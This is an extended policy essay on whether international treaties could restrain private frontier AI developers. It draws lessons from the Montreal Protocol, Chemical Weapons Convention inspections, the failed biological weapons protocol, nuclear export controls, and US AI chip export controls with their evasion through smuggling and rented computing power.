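HFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol's parties agreed at a meeting in Kigali in October 2016 to phase them down too. Industrial countries have to cut their use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036.

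Much of the American industry supported this amendment, including the old CFC lobby group, by then renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. Honeywell also supported it, as did Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business when it split off in 2015. Both companies had developed newer refrigerants that would sell better if HFCs became scarce. When a rival HFC producer, Mexichem, sued the EPA over its domestic HFC limits, Honeywell and Chemours joined environmentalists in defending them, according to NRDC's *Court Strikes Down Sensible Limits of Super-Pollutant HFCs*.

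This is stronger evidence for the profit explanation than DuPont's change of position in 1986, because companies took opposite sides over the same rule and the ones with a substitute ready were in favour. Nothing as urgent as the ozone hole was pushing them to act, although climate policy was putting growing pressure on HFCs in Europe and elsewhere.

In the case of Kigali, producers' support also could not make up for missing legal authority. In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down much of the EPA's rule, holding that a law written to replace ozone-depleting chemicals did not allow the agency to make companies replace HFCs, which do not deplete ozone. Congress passed a new law in December 2020, and the Senate did not approve the Kigali Amendment until September 2022, nearly six years after the agreement.

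### What could AI companies sell instead?

People used CFCs for refrigeration and aerosol sprays and had no use for the chlorine, which damages the ozone layer. Chemists could therefore remove most of the harm and leave customers with much the same product. People who buy access to a frontier AI system are paying for its general capability, which is also a large part of what could make it dangerous, so it is unclear whether a company could remove the danger and still sell the capability.

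Specialised systems would partly substitute for general-purpose ones. A model that designs proteins or reads medical scans might be very profitable even if it could do little else, and a cap on general-purpose training would send more money and talent into such work. But many customers want one system that can handle whatever they ask.

If no one could train a better model, the leading developers might instead gain by selling their existing models for years without paying for the next training run. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that outsiders could have seen DuPont's proposed limit on CFCs as a way of propping up prices, and a cap on AI training might likewise prop up prices for the leading companies. Companies that were behind would resist a cap that kept them there, as would investors who had paid for growth. A cap well below the level of existing models, like the one Scher and colleagues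 propose, would also allow less improvement than one just above that level.

The clearest winners would probably be companies that don't develop AI models. If a treaty required every large data centre to use chips that could record and prove what they had computed, chip makers would have a new product and customers obliged to buy it, much like Honeywell and Chemours. Auditors and testing companies would also gain. Support from these companies could help governments, but it would not reduce the developers' opposition.

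AI developers also have more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so a failed bet on substitutes would have done the company limited damage. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. Google and Microsoft have other businesses, but they are investing as if AI will be central to all of them.

Trade limits might give AI developers some of the incentive to comply that a substitute gave CFC producers, since a developer shut out of most of the world's markets or chip supply would gain less from breaking the rules. But the United States and China are each so important to the AI market that the other members would struggle to reach a tipping point unless both joined.

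On balance, the Montreal Protocol supports the view that treaties can restrain private companies, even ones that fought regulation for more than a decade, provided the rules leave them a tolerable business. Sceptics are right that frontier AI developers may not have one under such rules. The case also gives considerable support to people who put national regulation first, since DuPont and the Reagan administration both preferred a treaty because they expected American law to restrict CFCs anyway. The equivalent for AI would be a statute that obliged the US government to limit dangerous training runs whether or not China did the same, and Congress has not passed one.

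## Can foreign inspectors check private plants? The Chemical Weapons Convention

In the Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty that entered into force in April 1997, governments agreed to let foreign inspectors into private chemical plants. They did so because a plant that makes nerve agent may release nothing that foreigners can measure, and from outside it can look like a pesticide factory. By contrast, scientists were able to trace illegal CFC-11 to eastern China without entering a factory because the gas drifted abroad.

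*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that earlier arms control treaties had barely touched private industry. The 1987 missile treaty let Soviet inspectors into two contractor-run American factories, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty covered a fairly small number of civilian plants. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, with roughly a third of the world's capacity.

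If foreign inspectors can check an industry of that size, checking a handful of AI companies seems more plausible. But the precedent also depends on how little American chemical companies had to give up, since they had stopped making chemical weapons long before the treaty and supported the ban.

### What a company has to declare

Most chemicals that could go into a weapon also have lawful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint ink and is easy to convert into mustard agent. The Convention therefore outlaws holding any toxic chemical without a legitimate purpose, or in a larger quantity than that purpose could explain. This rule also covers agents that do not yet exist.

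Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so they work from lists. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, because an owner might adapt the equipment to make weapons. The table takes inspection thresholds and time limits from the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* and notice periods from India's National Authority CWC.

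| Class of chemical | Example | Yearly amount above which inspectors can visit | Minimum notice | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | Agreed for each facility |
| Schedule 2: some lawful uses | Thiodiglycol | 10 tonnes for most, less for three toxic ones | 48 hours | 96 hours |
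| Schedule 3: large-scale lawful uses | Phosgene | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies must declare Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals at smaller amounts than those that allow an inspection. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a company must file a declaration from one tonne a year, but inspectors can visit only above ten tonnes. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it must file from 30 tonnes a year. The company files with an office of its own government, which sends the national figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. OPCW (2026) records that 66 countries with something to declare met the March 2026 deadline for reports on 2025, and another six reported that they had nothing to declare.

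British officials contact about 350 organisations each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 66 of them declared plants making bulk organic chemicals, half as many as in 1997. Nine declared Schedule 2 activities, one declared Schedule 1 activities, and none declared Schedule 3 production.

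### One inspection, from notice to report

If an American company makes 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers and has declared its output, the OPCW may select its plant for a routine visit. The OPCW then notifies the State Department at least 48 hours before the visit, and the State Department notifies the company in writing.

At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that manages these visits, asks whether the company consents. It also offers to send officials early to help staff prepare. If the company refuses to admit the inspectors, the bureau seeks an administrative warrant.

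Staff can then prepare the plant by covering equipment whose design is secret, logging off computers, blacking out unrelated figures in the records and planning a route around sensitive areas. They have to tell the officials what is confidential, because the officials will not treat anything else as a business secret.

When the inspectors arrive, someone from the plant briefs them for up to three hours. The 96-hour limit starts only after the briefing. The inspectors tour the site and then go through the plant in detail. They can start where raw materials arrive, follow the pipes past the outside of the reaction vessels, and finish at waste treatment.

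They also compare the company's production logs, inventories and shipping records with its declaration. If the company began the year with 2 tonnes of a chemical, made 15 and sold 13, it should have 4 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 3, the inspectors will want to know where the other tonne went. They check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, and on some visits they analyse samples.

American officials stay with the inspectors throughout, and the leader of the American team decides whether each request for access is reasonable. At the end, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings, the officials and the company check them for mistakes, and the leaders of both teams sign them. The OPCW sends its final report, which has no pass or fail grade, about two weeks after the inspectors return home. The company then tells the bureau what the visit cost in staff time, legal fees and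 lost production.

In 1993 the industry's main worry about these visits was that inspectors from rival countries would steal trade secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that good preparation could contain the risk, and that inspections might add only slightly to the many other opportunities for industrial espionage. Later evidence supports this. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations for the treaty's 2008 review, reported no major problems with the way the OPCW handled confidential information. The council is the chemical industry's main global lobby, so it would have had good reason to complain if there had been any.

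Secrets are easier to protect in a chemical plant than they would be in an AI laboratory. An inspector can measure what goes into a reactor and what comes out without learning how the company runs it, but would learn much more by reading an AI company's training code.

### How often the inspectors come

Inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The OPCW approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India (2025) pointed out that 241 would only restore the pre-Covid level. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection, so 210 visits a year would reach about one in 24.

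From 2023 to 2025, inspectors made 13 visits to British plants in the bulk organic class, or about one visit to each plant every 16 years. Operators of Schedule 2 sites, which are more dangerous, could expect a visit about every seven years.

Visits this rare are unlikely to catch a determined cheat. If each bulk organic plant has a one in 16 chance of a visit each year, a plant that broke the rules for five years would have about a 28 per cent chance of being inspected, and the inspector would still have to notice something wrong. The International Council of Chemical Associations accepts this and describes routine visits as a way to build confidence between countries. In its view, governments that suspect a violation should use challenge inspections, which any party can demand at short notice.

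The system can work with so few visits partly because an ordinary chemical company has little to gain from making weapons. A company that would profit greatly from a forbidden activity would need much closer watching.

### Why chemical companies supported the ban

The American industry had not always cooperated. Some companies made chemical weapons during the First World War, and part of the industry later lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons in war. The Office of Technology Assessment dates the change to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputations.

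In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 per cent of American production capacity, began to support negotiations for a complete ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected that opposing a ban would damage their image, and they wanted to help write the rules rather than leave them to diplomats.

Companies then became closely involved in the details. Governments and manufacturers held trial inspections at working plants to test whether the draft procedures were practical. In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra. They included representatives of companies with about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia jointly promised to help governments achieve a ban, and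 set up a group that met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

The industry even asked for wider inspections than governments wanted. In 1991 it proposed random visits to every kind of plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients, instead of concentrating on the makers of listed chemicals, most of whom were in Western countries. This would have spread the burden more evenly among competitors. The US government liked the idea until officials realised that it would expose sensitive military sites, and the negotiators agreed on a narrower scheme. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting national security secrets was a much greater problem in the talks than protecting commercial ones.

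In this case the companies were more willing than the government to accept inspections, at least after they had helped write the procedures. This counts against the assumption that private ownership is the main obstacle to inspection.

Trade gave American companies another reason to support the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, a rule similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. As the Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. Opponents of the treaty disputed this figure, which was only about 0.2 per cent of the industry's 1991 shipments of $292 billion.

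The threat to exports probably helped persuade senators, who approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 a few days before it took effect. It had much less to do with the industry's change of position, because the association had by then supported a ban for almost two decades. The industry changed its position mainly for the reasons it had in 1978, above all that it had no weapons business left to protect.

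### The exceptions in American law

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act only in October 1998, a year and a half after the treaty took effect, and routine inspections of American industry did not begin until 2000. The Act makes it a crime to make, possess or use chemical weapons. It also provides for declarations and inspections, and for warrants when a company refuses to consent to an inspection.

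The Act makes two exceptions that the Convention does not. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory.

The treaty does not allow a government to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who used this power to block one would break the treaty while obeying domestic law. The rule on samples is a less obvious problem. The OPCW uses laboratories in different countries so that nobody has to trust the accused government's own chemists. If inspectors found a suspicious residue in Texas, other governments would have to trust an American laboratory to identify it.

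These exceptions have caused little trouble for routine inspections of American companies, but they weaken the principle that the treaty applies equally to all its members. Any other government could claim the same exceptions, and the United States would have a weak case for objecting.

Courts can also narrow an implementing law. After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob at least two dozen times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, which closely follows the treaty's broad definition of a weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

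In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the law to cover a purely local crime, which U.S. states normally punish. He did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed Congress to go that far in carrying out a treaty. The other three thought it would not.

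The ruling did not affect inspections of chemical plants, and it should not prevent Congress from limiting frontier AI. Training a large model to sell across the country is plainly interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate with or without a treaty. But the case shows the risk of copying a treaty's broad language into a statute. If Congress wanted an AI law to cover universities or small local firms, it would be wise to name them.

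### When the government is the violator

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared sites. For other sites, a government can request a challenge inspection, and the accused government must admit the inspectors unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop them. As of October 2025, no government had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW.

Governments may be reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind an accusation, or may fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. A search that found nothing would also help a guilty government that had hidden its weapons well. Nobody has used the power to demand these inspections in almost thirty years, so it probably does little to deter cheating.

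Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that its government had declared. They repeatedly warned that the declaration was inaccurate and incomplete, and they documented further chemical attacks, some of which they attributed to the Syrian armed forces. But they could not find out what was missing until President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

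Assad's government declared 26 sites. The OPCW has since received information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In August 2026 inspectors and the new Syrian authorities destroyed 42 munitions from the old programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

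In Syria, the inspectors were good at detecting that something was wrong, and in 2021 the other parties suspended some of the country's rights under the treaty. But nobody could make a hostile government cooperate. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a government ran its own secret training project or hid a favoured company's work.

Some chemicals also fall outside routine inspection. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) explains that governments must declare the riot control agents they keep for police work but do not have to let inspectors check the stocks. Laboratories confirmed that samples from the front lines in Ukraine contained one of these agents, CS, which the treaty forbids armies to use as a method of warfare. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference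 of the States Parties*, Britain blames Russia for using riot control agents there and asks the OPCW to identify those responsible.

The record on private companies looks much better, though it is hard to know how much of this is due to the inspectors. National enforcement has been patchy. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations complained that more than half of the treaty's members still had no implementing law. More recently, the OPCW found that of 24 countries in and around the Middle East, two of which have not joined the treaty, 14 had comprehensive laws, five had partial ones and five had none. A company in a country without such a law may not have to make any declaration, even if its government joined the treaty years ago.

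The inspectorate also depends on governments for money. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its annual budget. The United States, its largest contributor, had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share by October, according to an expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid American share is about what Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together planned to spend every ten minutes in 2026. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that the director-general had asked every division to pause operational work from that date while the inspectorate revised its plans for 2027.

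### Why germ weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. They had a nearly complete draft by the spring of 2001. That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them the United States could not support it, even with changes.

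Mahley argued that the draft would not help governments verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. They had more reason to worry than chemical companies, because a competitor could grow a valuable microbe from a few stolen cells. A drug company could also lose years of research if an inspector discovered which product it was developing.

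The companies were not solely to blame for the protocol's failure. European governments also had large drug industries to protect, yet they supported the protocol. The technical objection was also serious, because the equipment that makes vaccines can grow germs for a weapon, and a small sample can become a large stock within days. Inspectors therefore had no measure as useful as the tonnage thresholds for chemicals.

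The US government also had secrets. In September 2001 the press revealed that it had been researching defences against germ weapons, and foreign inspectors might have taken some of this research for weapons work. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment.

The drug companies' opposition probably mattered most because it left the biological protocol without powerful supporters in Washington. Chemical companies had helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections and then lobbied the Senate to accept them. The George W. Bush administration had enough reasons of its own to reject the biological protocol, but doing so would have been harder if the drug companies had been pressing it to sign.

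### Diversion and slowing

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention look for diversion, the use of a lawful product or plant for a forbidden purpose. They do not try to slow the lawful business. The thiodiglycol maker can double its output next year if it declares the larger figure. The treaty does cap each country's holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals at one tonne, but hardly anyone wants to buy those chemicals.

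Some AI rules would work in much the same way. Governments could require companies to stop customers from using their models to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. A company could obey such a rule and still train larger models as fast as it could afford to. It would have to pay for safeguards and inspections, and it would lose a few customers who wanted to misuse its models.

A cap on training would cost the AI industry far more. AI companies sell access to their models, and each tries to keep its customers by training a better model before its rivals do. The nearest chemical equivalent would be a treaty that limited how much plastic or fertiliser the industry could make. The chemical companies at Canberra might have reacted very differently to such a treaty.

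The inspection methods could still be similar, since an inspector who checks that a data centre is running finished models and not training new ones is also looking for diversion. But AI developers have a stronger motive to do what the rules would forbid. Large American chemical companies had given up nerve agents before they began to support a ban, whereas AI developers have raised enormous sums to train the next generation of models.

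That makes a visit every few years much less adequate, especially since a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. A company losing money every day because of the limit would also have much more incentive to challenge the inspectors in court than a chemical company losing a few days of staff time.

On balance, the Convention is good evidence that treaties can restrain private developers. Governments opened thousands of private plants to foreign inspectors without serious harm to trade secrets, even in the United States, where the Constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches. National laws supplied the warrants and penalties, but those laws alone could not have let the United States check a chemical plant in China.

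This support depends on whether companies can give up the forbidden activity without losing much. A treaty against the misuse of AI would probably meet this condition, and governments could expect at least some developers to help write it. A treaty that capped training would not meet it unless companies found another way to make comparable money.

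## Will governments stop their own firms from selling? Nuclear and chip export controls

American chemical companies had no nerve-agent customers to lose when they endorsed a ban on chemical weapons, but a company that exports reactors, machine tools or AI chips usually has a buyer ready to pay. An export control is a national rule that forbids the sale of listed goods or knowledge abroad or requires a license for it, and it makes the company turn that buyer away.

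Western governments have imposed export controls on private firms since the start of the Cold War, and have tried to agree with one another on what to withhold. Their record is good evidence of how far governments will go against their own companies' commercial interests. But the controls were meant to keep technology from other countries, and a government can do that without slowing its own companies' development of it.

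### From a treaty clause to an export licence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), binding since 1970, lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. Under Article III.2, no member may supply a country without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make material usable in a bomb, unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

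A customs officer can't tell from that phrase whether a particular pump needs safeguards. In 1971 a group of supplier governments began meeting under a Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list of items that do, which they published in 1974. They called it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

In the same year India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main suppliers, including France, which had not joined the NPT, then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines went further than the treaty by asking exporters to show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, even under safeguards, because a buyer could later expel the inspectors and use the plants to make bomb material. The guidelines and the Zangger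 Committee's list are political understandings that affect companies only through national licensing.

Suppose a German company wants to sell vacuum pumps to a research institute abroad. The pumps are on the national control list, which follows the suppliers' list, so the company applies for a licence. It names the final user and submits the buyer's signed promise about what the pumps are for. Officials check the buyer with the intelligence services. If they refuse the licence, they tell the other members of the suppliers' group, who are expected to consult Germany before approving the same sale. Without this notice and consultation, a French company could take the order. Preventing that is the main thing an understanding between suppliers adds to national law.

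### Sales that governments wanted

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, together with the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Brazil had not joined the NPT. The agreement was worth several billion dollars, and the reactor builder Kraftwerk Union needed foreign orders.

The sale was lawful because West Germany required safeguards on everything it supplied, but it went against the restraint that supplier governments were discussing in London that year. West German officials suspected the United States of objecting on behalf of Westinghouse, an American company that had sold Brazil its first reactor but could not offer enrichment technology. The West German government refused to cancel the deal when the Carter administration pressed it to in 1977, but promised to approve no more exports of plutonium plants.

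Brazil's debts and technical problems did more than American diplomacy to limit its nuclear programme. Only one of the eight planned reactors entered service, and the enrichment process never worked on a commercial scale.

Unlike West Germany, France gave in to American pressure. In 1978 its government stopped a French company from carrying out a contract to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan. Both governments had the legal power to block a sale, but they weighed the value of the sale against the danger differently.

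The United States has made exceptions too. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. In 2008 the US government persuaded the group to exempt India. The US government wanted India as a partner, and American, French and Russian reactor builders were interested in the Indian market.

### Laws that lagged behind

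Kraftwerk Union had its government's support, but other German exporters relied on weak enforcement. The chemical company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the 1980s, using paperwork for a supposed pharmaceutical factory in Hong Kong. The German government first played down American warnings and admitted the company's involvement only in January 1989. The company's head went to prison the following year.

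German companies and engineers also supplied Iraq with parts and designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors learned how far the programme had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which then focused on sites that governments had declared.

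West Germany joined the NPT in 1975, but its foreign trade law presumed that companies were free to export. After the scandals, legislators raised the penalties and made it a crime for Germans to assist such weapons programmes abroad. Exporters had to make a senior manager personally responsible for compliance, and needed a licence even for unlisted goods if they knew the buyer wanted them for weapons. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a list of dual-use goods, such as precise machine tools, that the trigger list did not cover.

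Japan and Norway had a similar scandal under CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, shipped four large milling machines to the Soviet Union, and a Norwegian company, Kongsberg, supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model.

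In 1985, an employee of a trading company told CoCom about Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union, but the Japanese government took strong action only in 1987, after the United States had pressed it with evidence. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, or about $16,000, for a sale worth around $17 million. Congress hurt the company far more by barring its products from the United States for three years. It's unclear how much the machines helped to quiet Soviet submarines, which had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

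Norway's government owned Kongsberg, so public ownership did not guarantee compliance. The case suggests that a foreign government with a large market can punish a company more severely than the company's own government is willing to. CoCom could not punish companies. It dissolved in 1994, and the looser arrangement that replaced it does not let one member veto another's exports.

### A private supply network

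Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and knew which companies made the parts. Many of these companies sold to Pakistan legally, because the export control lists covered complete centrifuges but not all of their components. The Zangger Committee added more components to its list in 1984.

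Khan and his associates later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For Libya, they ordered parts from companies in several countries and managed the trade from Dubai. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge components and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian law did not require an export licence for them. In October 2003 a ship was carrying some of these parts when American and allied officials diverted it to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

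The network could order each part from wherever the law was weakest, so if Germany or Japan had enforced their laws more strictly, it would have moved its orders elsewhere. An agreement among the traditional suppliers could not stop this leakage because Malaysia and Dubai were outside their group.

The United Nations Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It binds every UN member, whether or not it has signed any treaty on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each member must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that forbid private people and groups to acquire these weapons. Each must also control exports, goods passing through its ports and the money that pays for such trade.

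Pakistan passed an export control law within months, while Malaysia took until 2010. Governments report their progress to a Council committee, but the resolution doesn't define "appropriate" and sets no penalty for a government that does little. The resolution also depends on governments wanting to stop the trade. How much Pakistan's army knew about Khan's sales is still disputed, and if senior officers approved them, a better law would probably not have stopped him.

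Still, Resolution 1540 is the closest precedent for requiring all countries to pass laws about dangerous private activity. The Security Council could impose a similar duty for AI without waiting for each country to ratify a treaty. But the United States and China can both veto its resolutions, so neither has to accept a rule that would limit its own companies.

### Technology that a company invents

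Export lists work best when governments know which technology to protect. In the 1990s a small Australian company, Silex Systems, developed a way of enriching uranium with lasers. A plant using it might need less space and electricity than older plants, which would make a secret plant harder to find. In 2001 the US Department of Energy classified the technology, an unusual step because private research had produced it.

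Classification kept the details from foreigners but did not stop companies from developing the process. General Electric bought a licence for it, and its enrichment venture applied to build a commercial plant in North Carolina. In 2010 the American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require an assessment of the proliferation risk before licensing such plants. The Commission approved the plant in 2012 and later rejected the request. The venture never built the plant, mainly because demand for enriched uranium was weak.

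American officials treated the technology as too dangerous to export but safe enough to develop at home. Even without exports, a working American plant might have encouraged other countries to try the process by showing that it could succeed. Frontier AI has the same problem, since each public release shows foreign developers what is possible.

### Did the controls slow proliferation?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Supplier controls are only part of the reason the number is lower than he feared. Many countries that could have built a bomb decided against it, often because an ally promised to defend them.

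*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that states that had received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than states that hadn't. This suggests that withholding such help makes countries less likely to get the bomb. But countries that want a bomb also look harder for help, so part of the difference may come from their motives.

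Kemp (2014) is more sceptical in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, arguing that a small team of engineers can develop simple centrifuges without much foreign equipment. Iraq is a partial example because it imported centrifuge parts but also tried to enrich uranium with large magnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and later declassified. Libya bought thousands of parts from Khan's network but never produced a useful amount of enriched uranium, because it lacked people who could make the machines work.

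Baker reports that the early inspection system repeatedly missed secret facilities, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Nuclear supplier controls probably delayed weapons programmes by years and made them more expensive, particularly in countries with little industry. They had less effect on countries with many skilled engineers. China has more engineers than any country these controls have stopped, so it is harder to restrain with chip controls.

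### Chips that fit under the threshold

The American controls on AI chips come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and no treaty requires them. BIS said its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". A company needs a licence to export the listed chips or the tools for making them.

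With a legal threshold, a chip designer knows exactly what it can still sell. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 and sold the slower versions in China.

In 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400. The H200, which Washington later allowed, is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has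 received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

| Date | American rule | How Chinese companies still got computing power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips and for chipmaking tools | Chips with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Stricter thresholds, which also covered Chinese companies' branches abroad | The H20, smuggling and rented chips |
| January 2025 | Licences for chip exports worldwide, never enforced | Rented chips in Southeast Asia |
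| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Licensed purchases |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting out large amounts of computing power | Too early to tell |

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a further round of controls in December 2024, when the bureau added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment and covered more goods made outside the United States. Such a rule can apply to a foreign company that has never signed an agreement with Washington if its product depends on American technology.

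The United States could not have controlled chipmaking tools alone for long, because the most important suppliers include Dutch and Japanese companies. The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. After talks with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan extended their licensing rules in 2023. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, names these controls among the reasons that computing power is scarce in China.

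There was no new CoCom, and the three countries' rules still differ. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, an American bill, is meant to make allies adopt Washington's limits. Eastland reported in early December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

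### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's total computing power. Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

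Chip smugglers, like Khan's suppliers, rely on false end users and intermediaries in third countries. In December 2025 an American officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment described in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. It had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

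Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, and only one covered Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds the increase. Even 65 would be few for a trade in which a single case can involve hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. The export rules covered only the movement of the hardware, so a company in Shanghai could train a model on chips in Malaysia and receive the results over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by Mint, estimates that in 2026 remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggling another 22 per cent.

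These estimates are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten for its total, and warns that without a better estimate, judgements about the success of the controls rest on "hunches".

The rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to end large-scale renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone who knows that listed chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP needs an American licence. The requirement applies worldwide and covers chips the data centre already has. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because the American government thinks smugglers are especially likely to use those countries.

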